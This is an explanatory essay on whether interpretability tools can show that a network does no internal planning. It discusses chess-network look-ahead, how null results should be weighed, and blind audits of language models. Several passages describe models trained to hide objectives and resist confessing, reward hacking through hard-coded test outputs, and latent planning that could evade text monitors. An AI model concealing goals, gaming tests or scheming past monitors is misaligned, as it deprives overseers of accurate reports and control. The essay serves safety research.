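# Can interpretability certify that a neural network does no internal planning?

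## What it means to say that a network does not plan

A neural network is a program that is trained rather than written line by line. Its designers choose a layout of simple arithmetic operations, and a training process then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well on some measure. The trained network may play chess or write verse, but training produces no explanation of how it does so. Interpretability is the field that tries to find that explanation, mainly by studying activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input.

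A network plans internally when it represents a future state, action or word in its activations and uses that representation to choose what comes before. Interpretability researchers have found such mechanisms in several networks. Showing that a network has none is harder, but some arguments for the safety of AI systems require it.

The worry behind those arguments goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training might produce such a network without anyone intending it, and the network's objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on. In the paper's toy case, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every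 door happens to be red. An agent that seeks red things would do as well in training as one that seeks doors, but in a maze with blue doors it may navigate skilfully to the wrong object. Showing that a network runs no internal search would greatly weaken this worry. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a more immediate reason to care, which is that a language model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text. Planning also bears on whether a system is an agent. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists it among six abilities that make up agency, along with self-awareness, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. On that account, a system that does not plan is less of an agent, but the lack of planning alone does not settle whether it is a tool instead, as some hold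 that it does.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, which treat their input as a set of positions. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the chess network Leela Chess Zero (Leela), each position is one of the 64 squares of the board.

Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This description draws heavily on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes the information within each position. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing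 Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a version of Leela with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer, and a residual stream of 768 numbers per square.

A network's output depends on its task. A language model produces a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Leela's policy output is a probability for each legal move, which the network computes from the final vectors at the move's starting and destination squares.

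The complete Leela engine does search in the ordinary sense. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that tries out lines of play and uses the network to assess the resulting positions. Jenner and colleagues removed the tree search. The network alone, with one forward pass per position, still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Any planning it does must happen inside that pass.

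### Written plans and internal ones

Language models often write out their plans. A model may outline an essay before writing it, or work through a problem in text before answering, which is called a chain of thought. Anyone can read these plans, so the dispute is only over plans that exist in the activations and are never written out.

A language model's written text is a poor guide to its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and a parallel one that works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A transcript without a plan is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain none, and a plan that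 does appear in the transcript may not match anything in the activations.

A plan can also persist beyond a single forward pass without appearing in the model's output. When a language model produces its tenth word, its attention heads can draw on activations at the first nine positions, so something computed early can guide much later words.

### Look-ahead, search and the two directions of planning

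Look-ahead means representing and using future steps along at least one line of play or text. Jenner and colleagues illustrate it with a chess puzzle in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black must capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network could choose the knight move because it tends to work in similar positions. It would be using look-ahead if it represented the rook's later move to h4 and chose the knight move because of it.

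Search requires more than look-ahead. A network that searches generates several alternative futures, evaluates them and chooses by comparing them. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela on difficult puzzles, but said they had not tested whether the network compares lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later gave evidence that Leela processes several possible move sequences, and information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This is a step towards search, but a network could hold several lines in its activations without scoring them against each other.

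The usual example in language is a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote the second line, activations at the line break already represented "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit". The representation of "rabbit" made the line more likely to end in that word. This is forward planning, in which an early internal representation of a later output causes that output. The representation also promoted the word "like" halfway through the line, which helped lead to "rabbit". This is backward planning, in which the representation shapes the steps that lead up to the planned output.

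Hanna and Ameisen turned forward and backward planning into a formal test. For an input of *n* tokens and a planned token *t*, forward planning requires a representation that causes the model to output *t* at some position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so predicting the next token does not count. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to produce a context in which *t* fits. They count a model as planning only if it meets both conditions.

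The second condition excludes many cases. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the model needs no knowledge of Texan geography to predict the word "is", so the representation of Austin probably doesn't affect the words before "Austin". Hanna and Ameisen also imagine a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. An observer could easily predict its future outputs from its activations, but it would be strange to say that the model plans.

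### Why "search" has no agreed boundary

The definition of search does not settle whether the choice between "rabbit" and "habit" was a search, and better data might not either. Two candidates were active and one prevailed. One could describe this as generating options and comparing them, or as rhyme and meaning activating both words, one more strongly than the other, without any evaluation.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that there was no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that this would make it hard to judge whether a given network is one. But they insisted that being an optimizer depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very effectively but is not an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching beforehand.

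Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. A selection process can try any option in a space, gets feedback on each one it tries, and only has to end with a good one. The standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly builds a candidate solution and scores it. A control process gets only one run, so every action counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, reading its sensors and adjusting its course as it goes. Many systems are both. A chess program is a controller in the real game because it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by running a selection process internally.

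Demski looked for a single criterion that would separate selection from control and found exceptions to each candidate. Accuracy of feedback does not separate them, because game-tree search is selection even though it scores moves only approximately, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another candidate is whether only the final result matters or every step does. This classifies most cases correctly, but it fails for natural selection, which is clearly a selection process even though it runs live and every step counts. Demski ended up unsure, and inclined to think that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

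A later post, *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), further blurs the line between search and control. Even a thermostat can be described as searching over the options "up" and "down". And because a forward pass has a limited number of steps, a network cannot run an open-ended search and has to approximate one with a series of heuristics, which is also how one would describe a controller. To cover every kind of search, the post defines it as a process that generates sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between), keeps turning them into new sets, and stops when it has chosen one action. The post then rejects this definition as too broad to tell anyone what to look for.

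It is hard to show that a network does not plan, because the result depends on how planning is defined. A test for something narrow, such as an explicit tree of moves with a score on each branch, may miss a procedure that gives the network the same benefit but resembles no textbook algorithm. If the definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, hardly any useful network will count as non-planning.

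Demski supposes that a guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and set its course by formula, without comparing alternatives. That isn't search, so Hubinger and colleagues would not call the missile an optimizer. But if its formulas predict where the target will be, it is planning internally, because it represents a future state and steers by it. It is also dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues had assumed that search is what gives a system a coherent objective, though they conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A network that does no search may therefore still plan, and ruling out either one would not show that the network has no goal.

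### The tools

One way researchers test for planning is with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the move two turns ahead, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the network uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The researcher replaces the activation with the one from a different input, such as the same chess position with one piece moved, and measures the effect on the output. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, often by setting it to zero, to see what changes. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the output in a given direction.

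Feature dictionaries give researchers units to examine inside a network. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to re-describe the activations, or a layer's computation, as a few active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The representation of "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a dictionary of 30 million features.

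Different tools can lead to different conclusions about whether a network plans. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes on three families of language models and could read information about the coming rhyme in all of them. When they used patching, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

### Three claims of absence

"This network does not plan" can stand for any of three statements, here in rising order of strength:

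1. Researchers found no planning on the inputs they tested.
2. The network does not plan on its normal inputs.
3. The network cannot plan on any input.

"Not found" describes the result of a test, and it can be true even when the test was a bad one. Jenner and colleagues never claimed that Leela looks ahead in every position, and Cruz found that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. A team that tested only quiet positions might find nothing in a network that looks ahead whenever the tactics get complicated. Watching the network play would not fix this. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in Leela. If so, a short-sighted move may come from a network whose look-ahead ran normally.

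The claim that a network "does not" plan also covers inputs that nobody tested. Inferring it from "not found" requires assuming that the test would have detected any planning and that the tested inputs resemble the rest. It also requires specifying the normal inputs, which is fairly easy for a chess network but much harder for a general assistant.

The claim that a network cannot plan covers every input, including those an adversary composes. No sample of inputs, however large, can establish it alone. Establishing it requires either an explanation of the whole computation or a limit on what the computation could be. Hubinger and colleagues describe one clear case, a model that learns the right output for each input separately, like a lookup table. Such a model never searches on any input, even if its stored answers are the ones a planner would have given.

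Experiments show only that planning was not found. A safety argument needs at least the claim that the network does not plan on normal inputs, and addressing the original worry requires the stronger claim that it cannot plan on any input. The agent that learned to seek red things goes wrong in mazes unlike those it trained on, so an assurance about normal inputs doesn't cover the cases where it fails. A developer who controls the inputs tightly, as with a network that does one fixed job in a factory, could reasonably settle for the weaker claim. When a system is open to the public, users decide what the inputs are, and it becomes hard to separate normal inputs from all inputs.

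Anyone arguing that a network does not plan also has to specify what kind of planning they mean. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku does no planning at all already looks false, because when it wrote rhyming verse, an upcoming rhyme word influenced the words leading up to it. Planning a rhyme is harmless, but planning to evade a monitor would be a concern, and a developer who wants to rule that out needs a test that distinguishes the two.

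## How much a failed search for planning is worth

If a team tests a network for one kind of planning and finds none, that result is weaker evidence than a positive result would have been. One well-tested example proves that a network plans. The claim that it does not plan covers every location in the network, every way of encoding a future state and every input, but a test examines only some of each.

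Locations are the easiest to cover. Leela's residual stream holds about 737,000 numbers per forward pass across all its layers and squares, and a researcher can read each one exactly. Encodings are harder, because a network might store a future move as a direction in those numbers or in some pattern that no current tool looks for. Nobody could test every input, since there are far too many chess positions to run, let alone prompts.

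A failed search for planning can be strong evidence that a network does no planning, depending on how likely the search was to find planning if there was any.

### A null result in numbers

Two error rates matter here. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of planning networks in which a test finds nothing. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of non-planning networks in which it reports planning anyway. If *p* is the probability of planning before the test, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a null result:

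*P*(planning | null) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

A test for planning might miss 40% of the networks that plan and give no false alarms. Run on 200 networks, half of which plan, it would find nothing in the 100 that don't plan and in 40 of those that do. So 40 of its 140 null results would be wrong, and a network with a null result would have about a 29% chance of planning. If the test missed only 5% of the networks that plan, 5 of its 105 null results would be wrong, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

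The starting probability matters too. The table gives the probability of planning after one null result, again with no false alarms.

| Miss rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 40% | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

The right-hand column is probably the relevant one for a large language model on a task where similar models have already shown planning. In that column, even if a test detects 19 out of 20 planners, there is still almost a one-in-three chance that a model plans when the test finds no planning. People will disagree about how likely planning was before the test, but if a team reports its error rates, readers can calculate the remaining chance from their own estimates.

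A test can also be so weak that its null result means nothing. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. It found no significant difference, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But if one treatment had been better by the margin that doctors cared about, the trial would have had only a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance. By the usual convention, a trial of two equally good treatments has the same 5% chance. The null result was therefore just as likely whether or not the difference existed, so it was not evidence that the treatments were equally effective.

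Counting weak null results can also mislead. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart-attack patients. Only five reached significance, yet the combined trials showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. Anyone who had counted 19 trials against the drugs and five for them would have rejected a treatment that worked. It is better to state the range of effects that a null result leaves open, as Altman and Bland (2004) urged medical authors to do in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*. A team that patches activations and sees no significant change could do the same by reporting the largest effect on the output that its data do not exclude.

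### Blind spots that tests share

If tests miss planners independently of each other, their miss rates multiply. Three such tests that each miss 40% of planners would together miss 6.4%, and three negative results would lower the probability that a network plans from 50% to 6%.

Interpretability tests probably don't fail independently. Probes, feature dictionaries and steering usually rely on the assumption that a network stores a concept as a direction in activation space. If some networks store future states in another way, all of these tests may miss them.

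Suppose that no available test can detect 20% of planning networks, and that each test independently misses a quarter of the rest. A single test still misses 40% of planners, so one null result still leaves a 29% probability that the network plans. A second null result lowers that only to 20%, and a third to 17.5%. More null results can never bring it below one in six, because out of 100 planners and 100 non-planners, 20 planners will pass every test along with all 100 non-planners.

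Running more tests of the same kind won't detect those 20 networks, though a test that works on a different principle might catch some of them. Researchers can't tell from the null results how often the tests miss planners, because a missed planner produces the same results as a network that doesn't plan. To estimate that rate, they need to run the tests on networks they already know to be planners.

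### Networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can measure a test's miss rate by running it on networks whose mechanism is known to someone else but not to them. A researcher who knows where the mechanism is can keep adjusting the test until it finds it. Researchers have found planning in some networks that play chess or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but testing on those networks would underestimate the miss rate because they are the ones in which a search succeeded.

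One alternative is to write the mechanism by hand. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler, also called Tracr, that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know exactly how the transformer works and can use it to calibrate their tools. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features overlap, whereas features in trained networks are thought to overlap. These differences could make compiled transformers easier for a tool to analyze. Size is also a limit, and *Tracr* concedes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

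InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained to implement a known mechanism. For 85 of them, the mechanism is a compiled program. The other implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers proposed for a sentence-completion task.

To train a network, Gupta and colleagues first assign each step of the program to one of the network's components. They then run the program and the network on one input, but swap in values from a second input for one step and its assigned component. The network is penalized if its output then differs from the program's. An earlier method used only this penalty, so a network meant to compute 3*x* + 2, for example, could get every answer right and pass every swap while components with no assigned step still influenced its output. InterpBench adds a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping an unassigned component changes the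 output. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they passed both kinds of swap every time on held-out inputs.

Gupta and colleagues then ran five automatic methods for finding circuits on those 16 networks. The best was ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, though a refined version of a gradient-based method called edge attribution patching was statistically indistinguishable from it. The plain version of edge attribution patching did poorly. Having known answers changed how ACDC compared with another method, subnetwork probing. An earlier evaluation, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found the two about equally good, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench. On one network, however, ACDC did worse than three of the other four methods.

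The answer key also has flaws. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their values, some components outside the built-in circuit affected the output. They say the circuits may not be entirely correct, although researchers also widely regard zeroing as unreliable. The second penalty only covers inputs like those used in training, so an unassigned component might become active on other inputs.

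Each network in InterpBench is very small and has only one task. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that a method that fails on these networks will also fail on large language models, but they don't claim that success would carry over.

A benchmark for planning could use the same technique. It would need some networks with built-in look-ahead and others that produce the same outputs without it. The miss rate in the first group and the false alarm rate in the second would be the two error rates used in Bayes' rule.

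### Blind audits of language models

With larger models, researchers have trained in a hidden trait and asked others to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a model trained to please the automated scorer used in its training and to conceal this. Three of four blind teams found the objective. All four teams examined the same model, so the 25% miss rate reflects differences between teams and gives little idea of how often auditors would miss hidden objectives in general. The same people also could not try again once they knew the answer.

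A successor study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), replaced the human teams with a software agent, which can repeat the exercise. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using one tool at a time, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and the agent did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

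With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool it succeeded in 58.0%, a miss rate of 42%, which is close to that of the worse test in the Bayes example. That tool had the model continue a wide variety of raw texts outside its usual chat format, without examining the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then had the tougher training against confessing. Ignoring false alarms, a failed search using a method with that success rate would lower a starting probability of 50% only to 44%.

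AuditBench also shows that shared blind spots occur in practice. The agent rarely noticed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that read or alter activations helped. A team that used all of these tools would have several null results but hardly more evidence than one null result provides. In another case, where models pass off code that hard-codes the expected test results as a real solution, the agent had the evidence but did not use it. A sparse autoencoder turned up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A miss rate therefore describes the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the results, and not just the tool.

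These figures do not carry over directly to planning, because none of the 14 behaviours is a planning mechanism. The agent also had to find out what kind of behaviour it was looking for. A team testing for planning already knows this, which should make its task easier.

AuditBench doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because every model in it has something to find and the agent always has to make its guesses. An experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) let a blind auditor answer that a model had no hidden quirk. The auditor read answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no planted behaviour, and reached that conclusion in only 49% of draws under one system prompt and 53% under another. False alarms at that rate also weaken null results, because they reduce the number of correct nulls. With a miss rate of 40%, a null lowers a 50% starting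 probability that the behaviour is present to 29% if there are no false alarms, but only to 44% if the false-alarm rate is 50%.

### How many networks a low miss rate takes

Even if a test catches every planning network it is tried on, that only puts an upper limit on its miss rate. A test that misses a share *m* of planning networks catches all of *n* independent ones with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. For small *m*, this probability falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of (1 − *m*) is close to −*m* and that of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, which statisticians call the rule of three, to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

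A team would need to run a test on about 300 planning networks, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of planners. A 5% limit would take about 60 networks. One miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If each of the 300 networks sets off at least one test in a set, the team can conclude with the same confidence that at most about 1% of similar planners would escape every test.

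Existing collections are smaller than that, and their members are not fully independent. A procedure that identified the hidden behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models would have an upper limit of about 5% on its miss rate. But each behaviour appears in four of the models. If the procedure tends to succeed or fail on all four together, the collection is closer to 14 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 19%. Running 300 inputs through one network would not solve the problem, because the resulting limit would apply only to inputs to that network and would reveal little about how often the test misses planning in a network that encodes its plans differently.

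An upper limit of 1% also differs from an estimate of 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such limits in further calculations out of caution may lead to worse decisions. It recommends using everything known about the rate, including how uncertain it is. If every miss rate is equally plausible at the start, 300 trials without a miss give an expected miss rate of about 0.3%. Another standard neutral starting point gives about half that. The choice of starting point matters a lot after ten trials but hardly at all after 300.

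### Whether planted mechanisms resemble trained ones

The argument assumes that tests work about as well on planted mechanisms as on those that ordinary training produces. This is its weakest premise, and there is now direct evidence against relying on it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in detection should therefore come mainly from the training method rather than from how often the quirk appeared.

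The differences were large. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain words. It led to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "students", fresh models that picked up a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that had it. For students of the directly trained models, the success rate was 16.3%. It was 10.8% for models that had the quirk worked into their original training data, which was meant to approximate how a trait might arise naturally. A null result from this tool would lower a 50% starting probability that a quirk is present to 37% at the 41.1% success rate, but only to 47% at the 10.8% rate.

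No simple rule predicted which models' quirks would be hard to find. Mixing in unrelated training data, which researchers had expected to hide a quirk, sometimes made it easier to find. Scores also changed when the same quirk was trained with new data, even if the training method and the strength of the behaviour stayed the same. The best results generally came from comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. If planning develops gradually in ordinary training, though, there may be no otherwise similar version without it to use for comparison.

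The results suggest that planted mechanisms are easier to find than natural ones, and that measured miss rates are therefore too low. Sheshadri and colleagues give one reason to expect this, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to be harder to detect the earlier in training they arise. But natural planning could also be easier to find than these quirks. The AuditBench models were trained not to reveal their quirks, while a chess network has had no training to hide its look-ahead. Szablewski and colleagues also ran their activation oracle on prompts unrelated to the quirk, whereas a test for planning can use inputs that call for planning. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's advantage on implanted behaviours carries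 over to natural ones.

Researchers could try to make the planted cases more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, in models trained on medical questions, several proxies for realism correlate with how well auditors do. The correlation does not show that realism causes the difference, and the paper warns that developers could optimise for the proxies without making the models any more realistic. Until these problems are resolved, a team should measure its miss rate on networks built in many ways and base its argument on the highest rate. Finding the planning in all of 300 networks built in one way would put a tight upper limit on the miss rate for that kind of network, but not for networks that learned to plan through ordinary training.

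### Whether the asymmetry is absolute

If finding signs of planning would raise the probability that a network plans, finding none must lower it, though perhaps by very little. This is because the probability before a test is the average of the probabilities after its possible results, weighted by how likely each result is. Some people still hold that a failed search never counts against planning, because they take literally the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Altman and Bland used the slogan as a title, but they were criticizing trials too small to detect anything. They did write that one can never prove the absence of a relation, and likewise no amount of testing on samples can prove the absence of planning. But they advised looking for evidence against the relation.

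Whether a positive or a null result is stronger evidence depends partly on the test's error rates. Consider a test that misses 40% of planners and raises false alarms for 5% of non-planners. If the initial probability of planning is 50%, a positive result raises it to 92% and a null result lowers it to 30%. With the two error rates swapped, a positive result raises it only to 70%, while a null result lowers it to 8%. Positive results count for more in current research partly because of the logical difference between claiming that a network plans and claiming that it doesn't, and partly because researchers have mostly designed tests to demonstrate mechanisms. They could design tests to miss as few planners as possible, but they would then have more false alarms to follow up.

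False alarms are a problem in interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A probe on the untrained model's activations classified film reviews as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy. Other researchers have obtained plausible features and circuits from random networks. A probe that finds future moves in a trained chess network is therefore weak evidence of planning unless it is clearly more accurate on that network than on a copy with random weights.

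This check is easy to run, because anyone can make as many random networks as they like and be confident that they don't plan. A stricter check uses trained networks that perform well without planning, but somebody first has to establish how those networks work, as they would for networks that do plan.

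## Networks in which planning was found, and what finding it took

The strongest evidence of internal planning comes from networks that play chess and Sokoban. We can't estimate from these successes how often interpretability misses planning, but the published methods show how many choices the researchers had to get right to find it. In several cases, a slightly different test on the same network found little or nothing.

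### Choosing the positions

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. (Each player's turn counts as a move, so the third move is the solver's second.) They kept 22,500 of these puzzles.

Most of the puzzles they discarded were too easy. They dropped a puzzle if a much smaller chess network, with 390,000 weights to Leela's 109 million, gave more than 10% probability to any move the solver had to find. Simple heuristics are less likely to solve a puzzle that a weak network gets wrong. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%. They required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because if the second move is unpredictable, so is a third move that depends on it.

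These filters make sense for showing that look-ahead exists, but a test for its absence would miss any look-ahead in the cases they exclude. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge one of these gaps. If Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may still have looked ahead along some other line, but that would be hard to demonstrate without knowing the line. The method therefore can't detect a network that plans badly, or one that plans well towards a goal the researchers haven't thought of. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about the second case.

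Activation patching also needs a second input to supply activations. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept alterations that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for it, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, by no more than 0.2. They then used the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. A cruder alteration, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the winning piece lands, would also have spoiled the winning move, but simple heuristics would have been enough to detect it, so patching would have revealed little about look-ahead.

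They even had to modify Leela, which normally receives the last eight board positions. Inventing a plausible history for every altered board would have been difficult, so they fine-tuned the network to work from the current position alone. The modified network plays as well as the original, and the attention heads they had already interpreted seemed to work as before.

### Guessing where the future moves are

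Leela could represent a future move anywhere in its network. Jenner and colleagues guessed, by their own account, that it would do so on the squares where the move starts or ends, because Leela's output for a move also comes from those two squares.

To test it, they patched one square at one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than that one, the altered square and the first move's destination. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to take a probability from 50% to 37%.

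The guess was only partly right. The squares where moves start mattered much less, and so did the square where the opponent's reply lands. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, though they suggest that the reply may usually have been obvious. Cruz later found with probes that Leela holds information about the opponent's moves, though patching their squares showed no significant direct role. A team might reasonably have assumed that a network looking ahead must represent the opponent's reply. If it had patched only the square where that reply lands, it could have reported that Leela does not look ahead.

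Having no guess could have been just as bad, because the third move lands on a different square from one puzzle to the next. If a team had averaged the effect of patching h4, for example, over all 22,500 puzzles, the few in which h4 matters would have barely changed the average.

### From one attention head to a probe

Jenner and colleagues next patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn to find how information about the third move reaches the first. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, and this weight controls how much information passes from one square to the other. In L12H12, the weight from the third move's destination to the first move's destination was often large.

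Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Leela has about 1.5 million such weights, so a researcher zeroing them at random would have been very unlikely to hit this one.

Other heads seem to work out what the third move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads that link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information from the square where the rook would land to any square except its starting square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test, which had lines of more than three moves. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect. This makes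 it hard to argue that Leela stores a likely third move without using it.

Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on L12H12. Attention heads compare the vectors at two squares, and the probe does the same. It takes the first move's destination *t* from Leela's output, then gives every square *y* a score for being the third move's destination:

score(*y*) = (*U* *h*<sub>*y*</sub>) · (*V* *h*<sub>*t*</sub>)

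Here *h*<sub>*y*</sub> and *h*<sub>*t*</sub> are the residual stream vectors at the two squares, and *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns. A second probe of the same form then predicts where the moving piece comes from. After layer 12, the first probe predicted the right destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. A linear probe that reads one square at a time can't compare two squares, and might have done much worse.

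The researchers used their guess about squares to choose which weight in L12H12 to examine, and they based the form of the probe on that weight. All of these results concern a single line of play, so even the probe's 92% accuracy is evidence of look-ahead but not of search.

### Weak results in a network that looks ahead

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues checked the other 17%, where the squares differ, and found weaker effects. For L12H12 the result reversed, and zeroing the single weight had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095.

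To examine this more closely, Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a destination. The table shows what happened when he patched one attention head at a time in three-move puzzles.

| Where the moves land | Result of patching single heads |
|---|---|
| First and second on one square, third elsewhere | L12H12 has the largest effect |
| All three on one square | Two heads in layer 11 stand out |
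| Second and third on one square, first elsewhere | No head has a strong effect |
| Three different squares | No head has a strong effect |

A team that tested only puzzles from the last two rows would have gotten a null result, even though the same method works on the same network for puzzles in the first row. The null result would also have been ambiguous, because patching one head at a time can't distinguish whether many heads share the work or no head does it.

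The results are also uneven for longer lines. In five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect if the opponent had recaptured on both the second and fourth moves and the fifth move went to a new square. It had almost no effect if the fifth move went to the same square as the opponent's fourth. A probe for the seventh move was more accurate on Leela than on a random network, but its accuracy was still low. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead, though the low accuracy could also be due to the limits of the probe.

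Cruz also used 609 puzzles to test whether Leela considers alternative lines. Corrupting the squares that belong to one line often made Leela switch to the other. One would expect this if both lines were active in the network, but it doesn't show how Leela chooses between them.

### Look-ahead that the output does not follow

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies the puzzles that Leela gets wrong, which Jenner and colleagues had filtered out. Its main tool is the logit lens, which feeds the activations from an intermediate layer directly into the network's output stage, skipping the layers in between. This gives a preferred move at every layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the final output was a different move. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles". Using filters otherwise like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648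 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

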